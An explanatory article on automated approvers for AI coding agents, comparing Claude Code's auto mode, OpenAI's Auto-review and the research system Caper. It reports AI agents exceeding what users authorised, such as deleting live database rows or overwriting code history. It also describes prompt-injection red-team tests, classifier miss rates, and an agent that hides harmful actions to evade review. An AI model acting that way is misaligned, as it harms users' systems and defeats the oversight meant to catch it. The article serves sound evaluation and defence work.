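Anthropic sells Claude Code and chose the dangerous commands, so it had an interest in the result and some influence over it. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Developers would probably pay more attention to a command aimed at their own company's database. But people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, which would have helped the testers.

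These limits make the exact figures uncertain, but only a very large error would reverse the result. People would need to be more than six times as good at spotting dangerous commands to match the classifier.

The result applies to people who approve a long stream of mostly harmless commands. It doesn't show how well an engineer would review a single important change, given the relevant documents and half an hour. Anthropic makes this distinction too. In March it described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

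That advice could easily fail if someone follows it by turning every prompt back on, because the important prompt may come after 50 routine ones. It is better to let the classifier handle routine commands and require a prompt only for commands that affect live systems, so that the person gets fewer prompts and a larger share of them deserve attention.

#### Sessions from real work

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

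But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, says he switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. His account appears in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site (Vorwerck, 2026).

This could produce the whole difference. Suppose half of the manual sessions involve live systems but only a fifth of the auto mode sessions do, and 12% of sessions with live systems end in serious harm in either mode. Serious harm would then occur in 6% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, even though the choice of approver made no difference. The experiment is much better evidence because every dangerous command in it went to both approvers.

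#### Tests that Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used the first results to improve the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

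Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

No attacks succeeded with auto mode on, mostly because of the Claude models themselves. With permission checks turned off, attacks on the latest ones succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a bigger difference in this test, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded against the OpenAI model without it. The auto mode result also covers only 72 different scenarios, however often Trajectory Labs repeated them. If those were a random sample of all such scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of the others. OpenAI has since released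 a new version of Auto-review.

### Wrongful blocks

An approver could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, so its catch rate should be read alongside its rate of wrongful refusals. The experiment with testers didn't provide that second rate, but in March Anthropic had tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

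The classifier has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders only what the first one blocked. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

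In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a developer who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Even a 0.4% false-positive rate can produce far more mistaken blocks than correct ones when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose agents send a million actions to the classifier and 100 of them are dangerous. If the classifier stops 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, it makes 89 correct blocks and about 4,000 mistaken ones. Anthropic says that a mistaken block usually makes the agent retry once, which is a much smaller setback than sending a developer back to redo a day's work. This is one reason an automated approver can be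 stricter than a person.

Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. But a count of blocks, like an approval rate, doesn't separate correct decisions from mistakes. Kunsman's report that the blocks he saw made sense is more useful, although it comes from one engineer.

OpenAI's figures have a different weakness. Auto-review accepted 99.1% of a sample of requests from real work, but OpenAI used users' approvals as the benchmark. If those users approved as hastily as Anthropic's testers, some refusals that look wrong may have been right. Auto-review also refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that people testing it had misled it into approving some commands.

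### Independent evaluations

The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that automated approval is better than constant prompts, but points out that auto mode still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Two independent academic evaluations report less favourable results than Anthropic's.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on tasks where the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, such as an instruction that left open which files to delete. Of the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81% of those the user had not authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The classifier did not review 93 of the 253 actions, because auto mode allows edits inside the project without review. Among the 160 it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked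 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The result still shows that people are useful when an instruction is vague, because the user knows what they meant and the classifier has to guess. An agent that asks "Do you also want to delete the copies on the server?" gets information that even a better classifier could not supply.

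The other evaluation concerns what the approver can see. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command's text may not reveal its effect. A standard command for clearing out temporary files can delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, because it follows instructions stored in each project. An approver that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

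Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the project before approval. It then gives an AI approver a short report of what changed and what the command tried to contact. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues tested it on 682 development tasks with a risk of harm and on 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage. Each of the 102 also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and blocking that version was a mistake.

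| Approver | Harm in development tasks | Harm from hidden damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode with another company's model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper by itself | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which used the same agent, approving model and surrounding software. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, so the second row doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier. They also designed Caper and one of the two tests. The result still makes sense, because an approver can judge a command better after seeing what it did. The report added about half a second to each command that Caper allowed.

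Running the command first works only if its effects stay inside the copy. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network during their tests. They still recommend human review for high-stakes actions.

### From commands to code changes

Some companies now let AI approve the code an agent writes as well as its individual commands, and that code can affect customers for years. The 89% catch rate doesn't show how well this works, because the experiment used clearly dangerous commands. A code reviewer has to notice subtler faults, such as a refund calculated on the wrong total.

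Mirage, a company that has to satisfy SOC 2 auditors, wrote in *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* that its code changes per employee rose by 146% in one year. If reviewers had the same total time, a change that used to get 20 minutes would get about eight. Mirage overhauled its architecture, development process and release tools, and human review was the remaining problem. A link to the post carried the headline "We don't require human review on most PRs anymore" (PRs are pull requests).

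Mirage interprets the SOC 2 criterion on changes as requiring human review in practice, or at least controls that prove "no single person can unilaterally ship" a change. The second option matters more because the criterion itself doesn't specify a human, and it also provides a useful test for an AI approver. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a change and an AI reviewer approves it. The developer still can't ship the change alone unless they can alter the reviewer's instructions, the required tests or the rule that blocks unapproved merges. If they can alter any of these, the AI's approval is close to the developer approving their own work.

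An auditor reviewing AI approvals would need different evidence from the name and date that record a human sign-off. For each change, the company could record the AI reviewer's version, its instructions, the tests it was given and its decision. The company would also need a log of who changed those instructions, and results from deliberately planted faults to show that the reviewer can detect them. A person should still approve changes to the reviewer itself, because otherwise the software could loosen its own rules.

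Before it changes its practice, the company must also rewrite any control that promises approval by a second engineer. Auditors may differ on what they accept. RK, the Vanta user who wanted to count an AI's pass as approval, asked whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit this way and what evidence the auditor had required.

#### How little human review is enough?

According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code team aims for the minimum amount of human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents" (a revert undoes an earlier change). This is a sensible goal because the team judges review by its results rather than by whether someone signed off.

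The effect of less review is also hard to measure. Suppose 1% of changes are normally reverted or cause an incident, and less review would raise this to 1.2%. The team would need about 43,000 changes at each level of review to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A smaller team could cut its review time, see no clear increase and wrongly conclude that the review had been useless. Some faults also take months to appear, and a security hole may cause no incident until someone exploits it. Testing review with deliberately planted faults would give an answer sooner.

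### Can one AI approve another's work?

An AI approver can have different instructions from the agent, a different task and no access to the agent's reasoning. Auto mode and Auto-review both use this separation. But the agent and the approver may still have learned the same mistakes. If a model has learned the wrong rule for rounding a tax, another copy of it will probably approve the faulty calculation.

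A second AI approver, like a second human checker, adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Buying it from a different company helps only if it misses different faults. Wu and colleagues tested five approvers that judged commands by their text. The approvers came from several developers and used different methods, but between 14.8% and 18.8% of the development tasks still ended in harm with each of them. Much of that harm was not visible in the text, so a sixth approver reading the same text would probably have missed it too.

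Giving the approver new evidence made more difference. Without a report of what each command had done, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins and allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. With the report, the same model's rates fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. A company that wants a more independent check of AI-written code should consider running the program against a customer's real order history before paying for a second AI to read the same diff.

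A company can also measure how often two approvers miss the same faults by giving both the same planted faults and recording which ones each misses. This produces a table like the one from Anthropic's experiment. If the two miss nearly the same faults, so that the second catches almost nothing the first missed, the second is not worth its cost.

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review isn't designed to protect against an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing, because such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it. They recommend adding other kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of the agent's reasoning.

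### Who controls the approver's settings

An automated approver enforces its settings, so segregation of duties depends on who can change them. According to Anthropic's settings guide for auto mode, both administrators and individual developers can describe which destinations to trust and which actions to block. A developer can't delete the organisation's entries, but can add an exception that overrides some of them. Anthropic calls this arrangement "not a hard policy boundary". An administrator who wants a firm limit has to use a different kind of rule, which blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

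The classifier ignores its own settings if they are stored inside a project, because the project could otherwise grant itself permissions. It does read the project's general instructions, which the agent also follows. A team can use these instructions to tell both that shared history must never be overwritten, but a mistake in them can also mislead both.

OpenAI gives administrators more direct control over the reviewer. Under its *Managed configuration*, they can set which reviewer handles approvals and what policy it follows, and users can't override either choice. Users can write their own policy, but the organisation's requirements take precedence. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry still goes through Auto-review, which can refuse it again.

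These details determine whether an automated approver can satisfy a rule that requires independence, such as the EU's rule for financial firms. An approver whose checks each developer can loosen would be hard to defend as independent under that rule.

Accountability should also depend on who controls the settings. Kunsman says of his own work with Claude Code, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is fair to an engineer who can choose the mode and who checks each action on live systems by hand, but less fair to a developer whose employer required auto mode, chose its exceptions and never showed them the command that did the damage. In that case, the person who approved the settings should have to explain them.
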